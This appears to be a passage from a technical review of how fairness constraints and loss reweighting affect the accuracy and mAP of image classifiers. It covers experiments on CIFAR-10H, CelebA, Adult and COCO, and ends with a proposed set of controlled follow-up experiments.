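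Sharma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10H, which adds about 50 human judgements for each CIFAR-10 test image. They made two yes-or-no divisions of the ten classes, such as animals versus artefacts, and used one as the label and the other as the group. Their curve lay below the error rates of all the competing methods except one, which computes a different lower bound. Even when no fairness was required, several methods had a higher error than the best possible classifier, so that extra error comes from the methods themselves and not from the fairness requirement.

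Their estimate does not cover ten competing classes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the best fair classifier for single-label tasks with any number of classes in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*. They note that earlier work left it unclear whether the lost accuracy was unavoidable. For demographic parity, the classifier adds a correction to each class's true probability, based on how likely the image is to come from each group, and picks the class with the highest total. In their tests, which included CelebA, enforcing fairness usually reduced accuracy, but enforcing equalized odds on the Adult census data sometimes improved it. The theory covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not confusion disparity.

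A crude comparison suggests that fairness required almost none of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR under the error-targeted loss at ρ = 0.1. Menon and Williamson point out that a completely random classifier is maximally fair by their measures, and even a partly random one can have a low confusion disparity. Suppose a developer takes the original ResNet-18 and replaces its answer with "frog" on a random half of the images. Every confusion among dogs, cats and birds halves, so the disparity falls from 0.074 to 0.037, and accuracy falls to 49%. The error-targeted loss had nearly the same accuracy, 51%, but three times the disparity of this half-random classifier.

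Making a classifier fair does not have to lower its mAP, which depends only on how the classifier orders the images. For a yes-or-no label and known groups, the best fair classifier keeps the same probabilities and applies a different threshold to each group. The order of the images therefore stays the same, even though some decisions change. For this reason, constant mAP is not enough to establish that a method's decisions are as accurate as before.

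### Both kinds of output on the same images

CIFAR and COCO differ in their images, networks and training as well as in the type of output. A fair comparison would vary only the type of output, and a few studies nearly do this.

Cui and colleagues applied the same class weights to softmax and sigmoid losses and trained with both on the same versions of CIFAR, in which the largest class had 10 to 200 times as many images as the smallest. They report that the weights improved results with both losses. But these weights correct for rare classes and stay fixed during training, so the experiment provides little evidence about weights that change with the network's current errors.

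*Class Imbalance in Object Detection* (2024) reports that weighted binary cross-entropy clearly lowered mAP in object detection, which is evidence against the idea that reweighting is safe with sigmoids. Reducing the share of the classification loss from 0.5 to 0.05 recovered some of the lost mAP, but the result stayed below the unweighted baseline. Weighted cross-entropy gave similar results. The weights had apparently upset the balance between classifying objects and locating them, a problem that an image classifier does not have because it does not locate objects.

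Two other comparisons do not settle the question of accuracy cost. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) adds a sigmoid branch to an ImageNet softmax classifier to produce better heatmaps of the image regions behind a prediction. It weights positive labels up to 999 times as much as negative ones, but the softmax part stays frozen and still chooses the class, so accuracy cannot change. *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function* (2020) cites a finding by Mahajan and colleagues that a softmax loss worked better than binary cross-entropy on photographs with several hashtags each. Researchers can therefore train a softmax on multi-label images, so they could also run the comparison on COCO.

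The deciding experiment would start from the CIFAR-10 collapse and change one thing at a time, with several separately trained networks for each change.

| Change | Likely cause if the collapse disappears |
|---|---|
| Score the same repaired networks by mAP | The measure |
| Train with ten sigmoids instead of a softmax | Competition between classes |
| Limit a confused image to ten times the ordinary weight | Extreme weights on a few images |
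| Repair for 6 passes instead of 60 | The length of the repair |

Researchers would need to score the sigmoid networks in two ways. If the classifier picks the class with the highest of the ten sigmoid outputs, its prediction depends on how the classes compare, even though the training loss treated each class separately. Researchers should therefore also apply a separate threshold to each label and count the errors.

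Researchers comparing the two settings would also have to check how much the networks confuse classes before the loss is reweighted. Li and colleagues show that a sigmoid for "dog" balances its errors over all non-dog images together, so very low probabilities on trucks and ships can make up for high ones on cats. Sigmoid networks may therefore confuse similar classes more to begin with.

The corresponding test on COCO is to repair the network for longer and report true and false positive rates for person, bus and clock alongside mAP. If the network still finds as many real buses as before when the disparity is 0.019, the small drop in accuracy is genuine.
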